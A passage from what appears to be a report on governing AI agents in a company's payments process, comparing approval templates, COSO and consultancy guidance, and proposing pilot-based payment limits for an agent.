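| Drawing on a credit line | Never | Never |

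The template is stricter about internal transfers. Two approvals make sense if the transfer creates a loan between companies in different countries, which can be hard to reverse. Requiring two approvals for routine transfers between one company's own accounts would use up attention that the distributor needs for payments to outsiders. Requiring approval to suspend a payment seems harder to justify, since a fraudster could have the money by the time somebody responds. The exception is a payment where a delay would be very expensive, such as payroll.

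The template gives each action a maximum exposure but has no columns for cumulative limits, expiry dates or stop conditions. A company that copied it would have to decide whether "under $1M" applied to each transfer or to the day's total. The template does specify what evidence to keep for each action, and the distributor should add this. The guide also recommends that whoever sets up an agent's task should not be the only person who approves the result. This sensibly extends dual control, because the wording of a task can determine what the agent proposes.

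COSO, a group of American accounting and auditing associations, has a less direct commercial motive for publishing *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026). Many companies use its framework to design their financial controls. COSO advises companies to treat AI output as claims that need checking and to name an owner for each tool. According to Accounting Today's *COSO releases guidance on internal controls for AI*, COSO also wants companies to test changes to an agent's workflow before they go live. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* summarises the guidance as matching human review and separation of duties to the risk of each use, which is also the reasoning behind the distributor's $10,000 threshold.

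COSO also suggests cross-checking outputs across "independent models", but the research on shared errors makes it risky to call models independent. Cross-checking can still find some mistakes, but agreement between two models shouldn't replace a person's approval or a comparison with the bank's records.

Consultancies mostly recommend moving slowly. EY's *How agentic AI is transforming treasury beyond spreadsheets* recommends keeping agents in an advisory role before letting them act, and setting up approvals and logs before expanding what they may do. The same page advertises EY's treasury platform. Uniqus' *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* argues that agents challenge the assumption that a company can separate duties by assigning roles. The distributor's design addresses part of this problem by giving the agent different credentials for different actions, but one model still reads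 the invoice, matches it and requests the payment. For payments up to $10,000, the independent checks are the payment hub's fixed rules.

America's brokerage regulator goes further and advises brokers to keep agents away from payment systems altogether. A company that follows that advice could still let an agent read and propose, the first two rows of the permission table, and would get much of the labour saving.

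A trial period can't fully settle when to go beyond those two rows. Callway and Grevy propose a 90-day pilot, in which the distributor's agent could prepare about 2,500 payments. Even if all of them were correct, the true error rate could be as high as 0.12% (at 95% confidence), or about one faulty payment a month. That estimate assumes that later invoices resemble those in the pilot and that nobody changes the model. The distributor could therefore start by letting the agent make payments of up to $1,000 without approval, with a daily limit of $20,000, and raise both limits only after comparing the agent's payments with the bank's records.
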